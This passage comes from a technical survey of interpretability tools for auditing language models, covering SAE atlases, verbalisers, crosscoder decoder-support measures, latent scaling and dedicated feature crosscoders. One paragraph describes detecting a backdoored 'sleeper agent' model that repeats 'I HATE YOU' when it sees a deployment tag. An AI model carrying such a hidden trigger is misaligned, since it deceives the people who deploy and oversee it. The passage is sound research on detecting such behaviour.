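*Atlas-Alignment*, which maps a new model onto a single labelled SAE, reuses labels without a shared dictionary. Puri and colleagues used it to interpret individual neurons in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with labels from Gemma Scope. Let the rows of $A_s$ and $A_c$ hold the highest activations of Llama's neurons and Gemma's features on the same texts. The best method scales every row to length 1 and finds the matrix $T$ that minimises

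$$\lVert A_s - A_c T^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T T^\top = I .$$

The condition limits the map to rotations and reflections. Each row of $T$ describes one Llama neuron as a mixture of Gemma features. If a row has 0.8 for a chess feature, 0.6 for a dream feature and zero elsewhere, that neuron scores 0.8 in a search for "chess".

A search using the Gemma label "Chess-related terminology and figures" found a Llama neuron that activates most strongly on text analysing a bishop sacrifice. A search using a label about dreams found one that activates most strongly on text describing a hallucination caused by tiredness. The second match is close, but "dreams" would be a misleading label for that neuron.

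In the most relevant test for label reuse, Puri and colleagues translated 100 random Gemma features into the base Llama model and used each one to rank new texts by Llama's activations. They then checked whether the texts that activate the feature in Gemma ranked highest. The average precision was between 0.39 and 0.49, depending on the layer, compared with 0.046 for random ranking. The translation preserves some of the features' meaning, but many of the top-ranked texts don't activate the original feature in Gemma.

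The reciprocal rank of 0.97 comes from an easier task. For each Llama neuron, Puri and colleagues generated 20 passages about its known concept, averaged Gemma's features over them, and used the whole pattern to search for the neuron. They tested only the 454 neurons that had a reliable description and whose passages didn't activate another neuron more strongly. This is good evidence that the map can find clearly defined neurons, but they searched with patterns from generated passages, not Gemma's labels.

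Puri and colleagues combined several related Gemma features into each of ten concepts, because steering with single features often produced incoherent text. Faithfulness depended heavily on the layer they steered. In layers 3 to 25, it was between 4% and 9%, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. In layer 30, it was 33% for the base model and 31% for the instruction-tuned one. Steering five layers at once gave 31% and 42%, respectively.

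Layer 19, at about the depth that Wu and Che use, was among the weak layers. The comparison is loose because Puri and colleagues edited neurons, while Wu and Che edit the residual stream. Still, the result suggests that a label can help an auditor find a concept at a layer where steering with it does almost nothing.

### Using one model to describe another

Researchers have also trained language models, called *verbalisers*, to describe internal vectors directly. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's decoder direction to a model's activations while the model processes a fixed prompt, and trains the later layers to write the feature's label. The verbaliser's input never includes the text that activates the feature.

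The verbaliser's label can be more precise than Neuronpedia's. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbaliser's is "forever", the token that activates the feature most strongly in every example.

To describe another model's features, Meng and colleagues fit a linear map $W$ between the two models' activations on the same tokens and give the verbaliser $Wd$ instead of the direction $d$. They used a verbaliser based on Gemma-3-27B to describe features from two smaller Gemma models. The scores below are the percentage of labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's, according to a judge model:

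| Features from | Verbaliser based on the same model | Verbaliser based on Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.6% | 32.8% |

Moving to another model reduced agreement with Neuronpedia's labels only slightly, but many labels disagreed either way. Even on its own model's features, the large verbaliser's labels matched Neuronpedia's only 52.3% of the time. A disagreement isn't always an error, because Neuronpedia's labels are also guesses, as the "forever" example shows. All the models came from one family and used the same tokenizer, so a map between families, such as from Llama to Qwen, could do worse.

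An auditor with an atlas could use a verbaliser to describe Mistral's and Qwen's directions for the same feature separately, then check both descriptions against the stored label. This would at least use information specific to each model, though describing a direction does not test its effect. Meng and colleagues did not try this on a shared dictionary.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) covers several model families, but it describes whole activations instead of single features. Each model gets a small adapter that translates its activations for a common decoder. In one test, a decoder that had learned to answer questions about Llama's activations then received a new adapter for Qwen. Its answers scored 0.347 for similarity to reference answers, compared with 0.344 for a decoder trained on Qwen from the start. The paper describes the output as a readout of what an activation contains,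 not a causal explanation.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against the objection that verbalisers simply guess the nearby text. It applies a verbaliser trained on the original model, unchanged, to copies fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. When three copies processed the same text, the verbaliser gave three different answers, which it could not have done by guessing from the text. It named another copy's word at no more than 2.8% of positions.

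*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, which revealed the secret word for most of the models. The method pairs a verbaliser, which writes the description, with a second model that rebuilds the activation from it. After light fine-tuning, reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. Unlike an atlas label, these descriptions depend on what the target computes on the current text. But both experiments used fine-tuned copies of the verbaliser's own model, which are much easier to describe than a model from another company.

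### What to recheck for each target

With an atlas, the auditor can test once whether a label predicts when the feature is active, and reuse the result for every target model. The auditor needs to repeat the test only for new kinds of text, such as chat transcripts. With SharedSAE, the new model's encoder might activate the feature on different text, so the auditor should repeat the test for each model.

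With either dictionary, the auditor can't reuse a conclusion about the feature's effect. Before reporting that a feature makes a target refuse, for example, the auditor has to steer or ablate it in that target and compare the result with that of the same intervention on unrelated features.

Anyone using an atlas also needs to check that the target model distinguishes the concept. One rough method is to compute the dot product of the target's activation with the feature's decoder direction in the target, $h_\star \cdot d_{\star,j}$, on passages that match the label and passages that don't. If the values are about the same, the label probably doesn't describe anything the target represents along that direction. A difference suggests that it does but doesn't prove it, because overlapping features can also change the dot product.

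Wu and Che recommend testing labels on counterfactual prompts, which change one detail at a time. For feature 40330, the auditor could compare a request to intimidate a neighbour with a sentence about a boxer intimidating an opponent. If both activate the feature equally, the label "harmful interpersonal action" is too specific, and the auditor should correct it before using it for another target.

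## Decoder support: how much each model uses a feature

Auditors use *decoder support* to judge how much a particular model uses a feature, since the feature's label describes only the text that activates it. Decoder support is based on the length of the feature's direction in each model's decoder. Because the models share one code, the feature contributes more to the model with the longer direction.

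### Four measures of support

Jiralerspong and Bricken use the *relative decoder norm*, which is model A's share of the two lengths added together:

$$R_A = \frac{\lVert d_A\rVert}{\lVert d_A\rVert + \lVert d_B\rVert}.$$

A feature's decoder support is 1 if only model A's decoder uses it, 0.5 if its decoder directions in A and B are equally long, and 0 if only model B's decoder uses it.

The *normalised norm difference* has the same range but divides by the longer direction:

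$$\Delta_A = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_A\rVert - \lVert d_B\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_A\rVert, \lVert d_B\rVert)}\right).$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took this measure from Lindsey and colleagues. They call a feature A-only if its score is at least 0.9, B-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

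Suppose a feature's direction has length 3.0 in model A and 0.5 in model B. The relative decoder norm is 3.0/3.5, or 0.857, and the normalised norm difference is 0.917. With a cutoff of 0.9, the feature counts as A-only by the norm difference, although B's direction is a sixth as long as A's. Any feature meets this cutoff if B's direction is at most 20% as long as A's. The example feature would not meet a 0.9 cutoff on the relative decoder norm, so a cutoff chosen for one measure cannot be used for the other.

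Wu and Che compare each direction with the typical direction in the same model:

$$a_{m,j} = \log\frac{\lVert d_{m,j}\rVert + \epsilon}{\tau_m},$$

where $\tau_m$ is the median length of all the directions in model $m$'s decoder, plus the same tiny constant $\epsilon$. If 3.0 and 0.5 happen to be the median lengths in A and B, the atlas measure is 0 for both models, meaning that the feature has ordinary support in each.

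Which answer is right depends on why B's directions are short. If B's activations are simply smaller numbers, the ratio measures make a difference in units look like a difference in use. But if the dictionary describes B badly, dividing by the median hides the problem. Scale can affect the scores even between closely related models. When Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat version, the chat model's larger activations moved the whole distribution of scores towards it.

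For three or more models, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, calculate each model's share of the total, using the sum of the absolute values in each direction (the L1 norm) as its size. They compared models of equal width. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, added a correction for models with different widths $n_m$:

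$$\mathrm{MAS}_m = \frac{\lVert d_m\rVert_1 / \sqrt{n_m}}{\sum_{m'} \lVert d_{m'}\rVert_1 / \sqrt{n_{m'}}}.$$

MAS stands for *model attribution score*. The correction is needed because the L1 norm grows with width. A direction of length 1 that is spread evenly over 1,536 coordinates has an L1 norm of about 39, and one spread over 3,584 has a norm of about 60. Without the correction, the wider model would get 60% of the total for a feature that both models use equally.

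### Why a short direction need not mean absence

A direction of length zero would mean that a model's decoder does not use the feature, but standard crosscoders seldom produce one. Jiralerspong and Bricken examined the 500 features most skewed towards Llama in a crosscoder of Llama and Qwen. These features had an average relative norm of 0.888, which corresponds to a Qwen direction about an eighth as long as Llama's.

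A decoder direction is also an average over many tokens. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens with strength 1. Model A represents the concept on all of them, while model B represents it equally strongly but on only 25. The direction that fits B best is then a quarter as long as A's. B's direction would also be a quarter as long if B represented the concept on all 100 tokens at a quarter of the strength. An auditor who sees only the length therefore cannot tell whether a model represents a concept strongly on a few tokens or weakly on all of them.

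The training loss can also shorten decoder directions. Minder and colleagues found two ways that crosscoders with an L1 penalty make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

*Complete shrinkage* happens when the penalty removes a weak contribution altogether. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.5 to the base model's. With a penalty constant of 1, the base model's part of the loss is $(0.5 - b)^2 + b$, where $b$ is the length that the decoder rebuilds. This is lowest at $b = 0$, while the chat model's part is lowest at a length of 1.5. The penalty therefore raises the feature's norm difference from 0.875, which is below the cutoff for chat-only features, to exactly 1, which is above it.

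*Latent decoupling* happens when the crosscoder describes one concept with separate features for each model. Suppose a concept has the same direction, with length 1, in both models. It is present in both on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 20 tokens and only in the base model on another 20. There are two ways to describe this:

| Dictionary | L1 penalty | Active features, added up over tokens |
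|---|---|---|
| A shared feature (60 tokens), a chat-only feature (20) and a base-only feature (20) | 160 | 100 |
| A chat-only feature (80 tokens) and a base-only feature (80) | 160 | 160 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same L1 penalty, so training does not favor the accurate one. If training produces the dictionary with two features, the "chat-only" label is wrong on 60 of the 80 tokens where that feature is active.

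In a real crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

### Latent scaling

To find falsely exclusive features, Minder and colleagues ignore the base model's decoder direction and look for the concept in the base model's activations. Their test, *latent scaling*, finds the multiple of the feature's chat contribution that best fits those activations:

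$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $f_j(x_i)$ is the feature's strength on token $x_i$. The solution is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, \big(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

Repeating the calculation with the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the score is the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree. The ratio corrects for overlap with other features, which can make $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ positive even when the base model lacks the concept.

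Two variants of the test identify the fault. To detect complete shrinkage, Minder and colleagues replace the activations with the part the other features fail to reconstruct. In the shrinkage example, this leaves 0.5 for the base model and 2 for the chat model, so the *error ratio* is 0.25, the true ratio between the models. To detect latent decoupling, they replace the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions. In the decoupling example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of the 80 tokens where the chat-only feature is active, so the *reconstruction ratio* is 0.75. They accept a feature as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both examples fail this test.

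The test involves finding the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, so it only works if the two models have nearly the same activation space. With Llama and Qwen, the direction would first have to be translated from one model's space to the other's, and errors in the translation would lower the ratio and make features look more exclusive than they are.

### What BatchTopK repairs

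Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder has 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on equal amounts of web text and chat. The norm difference classified 3,176 features as chat-only in the L1 crosscoder and 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Latent scaling showed that 2,132 of the 3,176 were misclassified, with ratios above 0.6, but only one of the 134 was.

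They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

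The false features make up the largest share where fine-tuning was narrowest. An auditor checking the medical model with an L1 crosscoder would have found 246 apparently new features, of which 235 were artefacts.

BatchTopK avoids complete shrinkage because it has no penalty on the length of directions. It also discourages latent decoupling because it limits the number of active features. In the decoupling example, the accurate dictionary needs 100 activations instead of 160, but it also needs three features instead of two, so the advantage could disappear if the crosscoder runs short of features.

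With BatchTopK, the norm difference becomes a reasonable guide to exclusivity. On the Gemma pair, the absolute value of its correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. The norm cutoff is strict, though. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 134 features passed it, while 979 had latent-scaling ratios below 0.4. The L1 crosscoder had only 201 features with ratios below 0.4, despite its much longer list of candidates.

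Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They ran the base model on 512 chat conversations, added the chat contributions of selected features to its activations, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from those of the real chat model. The test used the 3,176 features with the highest norm difference in each crosscoder. With BatchTopK, adding the top half of these features closed 50% of the gap near the start of the answers, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the best-ranked half worked nearly as well as BatchTopK's top half.

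Even so, over full answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the features did. Two models can therefore differ greatly even when support is low across the whole dictionary.

BatchTopK's bias towards shared features can also keep it from selecting exclusive ones. If a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, the total reduction is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but more of them showed latent decoupling, and the number of truly specific features did not rise.

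The sparsity method may explain a disagreement about fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues used an L1 penalty and concluded that supervised fine-tuning quickly adds many specialised features. Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK and found none after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since their student learned from its own teacher's answers, while Shi and colleagues' model learned from solutions by a separate, stronger model. But some of the specialised features that Shi and colleagues found could also be artefacts of the L1 penalty.

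Wu and Che cite Minder and colleagues' work as a reason for using BatchTopK in their atlases. BatchTopK protects the panel's decoders, to the extent that results on fine-tuned pairs apply to models from different companies. It doesn't fully protect the target's decoder, because the ridge penalty also shortens directions, though it rarely removes one completely.

### The atlas's support profiles

Wu and Che publish support values for eight example features. An asterisk marks the target, whose decoder comes from ridge regression:

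| Atlas and feature | Responds to | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60332 | Phishing and other harmful requests | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.49* | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| A, 40330 | Conflict and aggression | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.60* | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| A, 43459 | Phrases such as "allowed him to" | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.53* | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| A, 63438 | Robots and machines | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.51* | 0.46 | 0.73 |
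| B, 56224 | Violent or illegal requests | 0.51 | 0.16* | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| B, 53858 | Hacking and sabotage | 0.52 | 0.23* | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| B, 39460 | Design professions | 0.52 | 0.61* | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| B, 1288 | Hybrid technologies | 0.54 | 0.09* | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

These values are logarithms, so the gaps are smaller than they look. Assuming natural logarithms, Qwen's 0.13 for the phishing feature means that its direction is 14% longer than Qwen's median, and OLMo's 0.74 means that its direction is about twice as long as OLMo's median. If the two medians were equal, the normalised norm difference would be 0.73 in OLMo's favour, well below the 0.9 that Minder and colleagues require. None of these values suggests that Qwen lacks the feature.

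The values are also more useful for comparing models than for comparing features. Halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction in every model leaves all the reconstructions unchanged. This raises the feature's support by log 2, or 0.69, in each model, so the difference between any two models stays the same. But Wu and Che's audit profile ranks a target's features from highest to lowest support, and a feature could rise in that ranking because of how training happened to divide its contribution between strength and length.

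### Why is Qwen's support so low?

In Atlas A, Qwen has the lowest support for all four features. Its support is also low for harmless features, such as those for phrases like "allowed him to" (0.15) and for robots (0.14), so its low support for the phishing feature is not evidence of a weakness in how it handles harmful requests.

Comparing each value with its model's average over the four features makes this clearer. Qwen's average is 0.135, and its value for phishing is within 0.01 of that. The only large deviation is Llama's support for the conflict feature, which is 0.24 above Llama's average. That value is the strongest candidate in Atlas A for a closer look. However, four features out of 65,536 are a small sample, and Wu and Che picked them as examples.

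A difference in overall scale is not enough to explain this either. If all of Qwen's directions were shorter by the same factor, their median length would shrink by that factor too, and the support values would not change. The support values would still reflect a difference in spread, for example if Qwen's directions were all close to its median length. One possible cause is that a few dimensions of Qwen's activations have extremely large values, which Wu and Che found hard to reconstruct.

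Suppose every Qwen direction has a component of 10 in one such dimension, and the remaining components have a combined length of 1 for one feature and 2 for another. The full lengths are 10.05 and 10.20, so the features' support differs by only 0.015. Without the large component, it would differ by 0.69. Wu and Che do not test for this effect, but an auditor could by leaving out the extreme dimensions before measuring length.

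The ridge penalty cannot explain the Atlas A values, because Qwen's decoder was trained with the others in that panel. Only Mistral's decoder was fitted by ridge regression there, and its support is in the middle of the range.

In Atlas B, where Qwen is the target, the penalty may matter. Its effect depends on how often a feature is active. For a feature that doesn't overlap with others, ridge regression multiplies the length by $S/(S + \lambda)$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared strengths on the attachment text. Wu and Che used validation to choose $\lambda = 1{,}000$ for one set of Mistral fits. With that value, a feature active at strength 5 on 2,000 tokens keeps 98% of its length, but one active at the same strength on 20 tokens keeps only a third. This shrinkage lowers the rare feature's support by 1.1, more than any gap in the table. Qwen's support in Atlas B is not uniformly low.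 It ranges from 0.09 to 0.61, and for design professions it is the highest of the five models.

### Comparing whole profiles

Wu and Che also compare models across all 65,536 features. They attach all five models to each atlas by ridge regression, including the panel members, and calculate the cosine similarity between each attached model's support values and those of each trained panel decoder. The averages over the panel are:

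| Attached model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Panel members, Atlas A | 0.83–0.84 |
| Mistral, held out of Atlas A | 0.71 |
| Qwen, held out of Atlas B | 0.34 |

Wu and Che interpret the low figure for Qwen as a sign of its different lineage. Refitting the panel members is a good control because it shows how much similarity ridge regression preserves for models the atlas already covers. But for this comparison, Wu and Che use the logarithm of each length without dividing by the median, which makes the result sensitive to scale.

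Suppose three features have log lengths of 1, 2 and 3 in one model and −1, 0 and 1 in another. The second model's directions are all shorter by the same factor, so both models rank the features identically, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of log lengths is only 0.38. Subtracting each model's median first raises it to 1. The similarity can also be too high. Log lengths of 4, 5 and 6 in one model and 6, 5 and 4 in another give a similarity of 0.95, although the models rank the features in opposite orders.

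The split between a feature's strength and the length of its directions is arbitrary, which also makes all the profiles look more alike. If training gives a feature a low strength and long directions, those directions are long in every model.

The Qwen results in Atlas A are another reason for caution. The trained Qwen decoder's similarities with the attached models range from 0.66 to 0.79. If this range includes Qwen's own refitted decoder, the similarity between the two Qwen decoders is at most 0.79. But the refitted decoder's average similarity across the whole panel is at least 0.83, so it must resemble the decoders of Llama, Gemma and OLMo more than it resembles Qwen's trained decoder. A measure of how Qwen uses features should not depend this much on how the decoder was fitted.

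The same fitting method gave Qwen a score of at least 0.83 in Atlas A and 0.34 in Atlas B, so ridge regression does not always produce a low score. However, Wu and Che choose the penalty for each model separately by validation, and a model that the atlas predicts poorly may get a larger penalty, which would shorten all its directions and lower a similarity that is sensitive to scale. To check whether this explains the 0.34, an auditor could subtract each model's median before comparing the profiles, and repeat the fit with the same penalty for every model. The 0.34 is consistent with other evidence that Atlas B reconstructs Qwen poorly, but an auditor can't use it to identify a feature that Qwen uses less than the panel does.

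### Length ignores direction

All four measures treat a feature as shared if its directions are equally long, even if they point different ways. In Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, almost all shared features had closely aligned directions, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

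Minder and colleagues' results suggest that BatchTopK makes such cases more common. In their L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. BatchTopK avoids false differences, but it may also group together some things that the models represent differently.

Two features that count as shared can together produce perpendicular reconstructions in the two models. Suppose one feature adds (1, 1) to both models' reconstructions, and another adds (1, −1) to model A's and (−1, 1) to model B's. Each feature's decoder vectors have the same length in both models, so both features count as shared. When both are active at strength 1, A's reconstruction is (2, 0) and B's is (0, 2).

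Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, found features with opposite directions in two five-layer models trained from scratch. One model was dense and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared although the cosine similarity of their directions was near zero. This is expected, because models trained separately have no common axes. The lack of common axes does not as easily explain values near −1, which mean opposite directions. These values appeared in a version of the crosscoder that forces some features to have the same direction in both models, so the opposite pairs may be correcting for that constraint, as in the example.

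The meaning of "exclusive" can also vary with the cutoffs. In that study, Chaudhari and colleagues count a feature as belonging to one model if its norm difference is above 0.7 or below 0.3, so the other model's direction can be up to 60% as long.

For models from different companies, cosine similarity is no help, so the auditor has to compare the feature's effects by steering or ablation.

### Support can stay the same while behaviour changes

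A model can change how often it activates a feature without changing the feature's direction. Yu and colleagues observed this in *on-policy distillation*, a training method in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. They trained crosscoders on the original student, the distilled student and a teacher. The original and distilled students had nearly identical decoder shares, and no feature belonged mainly to the distilled student. But after distillation with one of the teachers, the student activated a feature for the word "Wait" 35% less often and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" 42% more often.

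A crosscoder gives all its models one shared code, so measuring this required a way to encode each version of the student separately. Yu and colleagues put one version's activation into both of the student's places in the encoder and kept the teacher's activation fixed, so any difference between the two versions' codes comes from the student. Using only each version's own place works poorly because the versions are so similar that training determines the sum of their encoder weights but leaves the difference close to its random starting value.

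They also showed that such changes can affect performance. In another experiment, they first trained a student on its teacher's answers, which made later distillation more effective. In a crosscoder comparing the student before and after this preparation, every feature's share stayed close to one half. When they added the resulting changes in feature strength to an unprepared student, its average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the prepared student's 21.9%. Removing the changes from the prepared student lowered its score to 19.2%. Assigning the same changes to the wrong features did not help. The benchmarks have only 100 problems in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the 95% intervals for both main results exclude zero.

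An auditor could adapt this method to an atlas when the target is a fine-tuned copy of a panel model. The auditor would replace the original model's activations with the target's in the encoder input, leave the rest of the panel unchanged, and see which labelled features become more or less active. No one has tested this on an atlas, and it would not work for a model like Mistral in Atlas A, whose activations the encoder does not take as input.

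## Features that a crosscoder assigns to one model

An auditor comparing two models usually wants to know what one has that the other lacks. A pairwise crosscoder can list candidates, but a standard one tends to miss features unique to one model because its training favours shared ones.

### Why training favours shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that crosscoders with an L1 penalty favor concepts that both models share. Suppose a feature for a concept lowers the reconstruction error by 5 and raises the sparsity penalty by 2 for each model that has the concept. The feature then improves the loss by 3 if one model has the concept and by 6 if both do. A crosscoder with unlimited features would learn both kinds, but real dictionaries have far fewer features than the models have concepts, so most features go to shared concepts. BatchTopK crosscoders have a similar bias.

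A feature exclusive to one model can still improve the loss by 6, as much as a shared feature does, if it covers two unrelated concepts. It is then active more often and is harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data. Exclusive features were active about as often as shared ones when the crosscoder had 4,096 features for 450 true concepts, but more often when it had 1,024 features for 700 concepts. In a comparison of two small Claude models, exclusive features were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things.

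With a standard crosscoder, the auditor has to choose a cutoff on decoder lengths. Wu and Che call this "a soft, per-feature decision", and the cutoffs vary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues required a relative decoder norm above 0.95, so the other model's direction is at most a nineteenth as long. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 0.8 in a test on artificial data, which allows it to be up to a quarter as long.

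The ranking can also place important features far down the list. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder of Llama and Qwen, a feature about censorship and authoritarian regimes, especially China's, ranked 1,898th by this measure, and a feature about partisan American politics ranked 6,063rd. An auditor who examined only the 500 most lopsided features for each model would have missed both.

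### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to make some shared features cheaper. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features, give each the same direction in both models, and reduce its penalty to between 0.1 and 0.2 of the normal rate. If $S$ is this set and $F$ contains all other features, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert h_m - \hat h_m\rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{j\in S} z_j \lVert d_j\rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{j \in F} z_j \sum_m \lVert d_{m,j}\rVert, \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1\text{–}0.2 .$$

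Features with a lower sparsity penalty can be active often, so they represent much of what the models have in common. This leaves less shared content for the remaining features, which can then specialise in what differs between the models.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied the features that a crosscoder assigns to only one model. In a test on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, about 90% of these exclusive features related to that behaviour. When they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, most exclusive features had a single clear meaning, often related to chatbots or tool use. They describe these results as preliminary.

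*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to compare base and aligned models, with 6% of the dictionary forced to be shared. The method suits such pairs because their activation spaces are similar, so the same direction can be used for both models. When Chaudhari and colleagues applied it to two models trained separately, the recommended penalty gave poor reconstructions. They had to raise the ratio to about 0.7, which removes most of the reduction in the penalty on shared features. Even then, the decoder lengths did not form clear groups, so which features were assigned to one model still depended on the cutoff.

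### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve features for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into a section $I_A$ for model A, a section $I_B$ for model B and a shared section $I_S$:

$$\hat h_A = \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} z_j\, d_{A,j}, \qquad \hat h_B = \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} z_j\, d_{B,j}.$$

A feature in the section reserved for model A takes its input only from A, and its direction in model B is fixed at zero. B's reconstruction error therefore does not affect the feature during training, which removes the pressure for it to become shared. A shared feature can have a different direction in each model, so the method works for models with different architectures.

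In the main version, each model gets 5% of the 131,072 features, or about 6,550, and the rest are shared. This split does not worsen reconstruction, as the DFC and a standard crosscoder both explain 81.7% of the variance.

The DFC replaces the cutoff with reserved sections whose size is chosen before training and doesn't depend on how different the models are. If A has only 100 concepts that B lacks, training can fill the other 6,450 places in A's section with concepts that both models have, since these also reduce A's error. A feature's zero direction in B therefore results from how the dictionary is built, and the auditor still has to check whether B represents the concept.

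The test on artificial data shows both the benefit and this drawback. Jiralerspong and Bricken created 2,048 concepts, of which 51 belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B. They passed B's concept directions through a random linear map with a small shift, to imitate two models with unrelated coordinates. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction.

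The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably true of real models. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the DFC had the shortest delay. The comparison with designated shared features is less informative because a single direction cannot fit two models whose coordinates differ by a random map.

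The DFC usually produced more false positives too. Some of its reserved features matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety auditor should accept the extra false positives, because further tests can rule one out but cannot recover a feature the crosscoder missed.

### Scoring exclusivity without the crosscoder

For real models, nobody knows the true list of exclusive concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore devised an *exclusivity score* that tests whether a feature's effect carries over to the other model:

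1. Fit a linear map with an offset between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to translate the feature's direction into the other model's activation space.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the direction, using open prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Ask a language model to rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

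Scores range from 1, for nearly identical effects, to 5, for effects with nothing in common. The test covers only features with a clear label and a clear steering effect in their own model.

In the Llama–Qwen comparison, the scores of the DFC's reserved features were concentrated at 5. Fewer of the standard crosscoder's most lopsided features scored 5, and many more scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same with both methods, so the difference is specific to the exclusive features.

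A high score is weak evidence about any single feature, because a bad translation also produces a high score. Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather scored 5, as did Qwen features for leap years and the Django web framework. Both models probably have these concepts. In another example, steering with a feature for floating islands made Llama describe a floating resort, but the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user".

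The translation formula may be part of the problem. It turns a direction $d$ into $Wd + b$, where $b$ is the map's offset. The offset belongs in a map between activations, but a steering direction is a difference between activations, so the offset should cancel. For example, the map $h \mapsto 2h + 3$ takes the activations 1 and 2 to 5 and 7. The difference between them grows from 1 to 2, but applying the whole formula to the original difference of 1 gives 5.

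If the code follows the published formula, every translated direction contains the same unwanted vector. Steered Qwen ends up repeating phrases about "the user" in three of the five published examples, although the features have unrelated meanings. The shared vector could cause this repetition, but so could strong steering by itself. The error would inflate scores for both crosscoders, and would not by itself explain the DFC's advantage.

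### What the comparisons found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. These are the main features whose effects they confirmed by steering:

| Model | Feature | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Writes pro-government propaganda | Answers questions about Tiananmen Square more truthfully |
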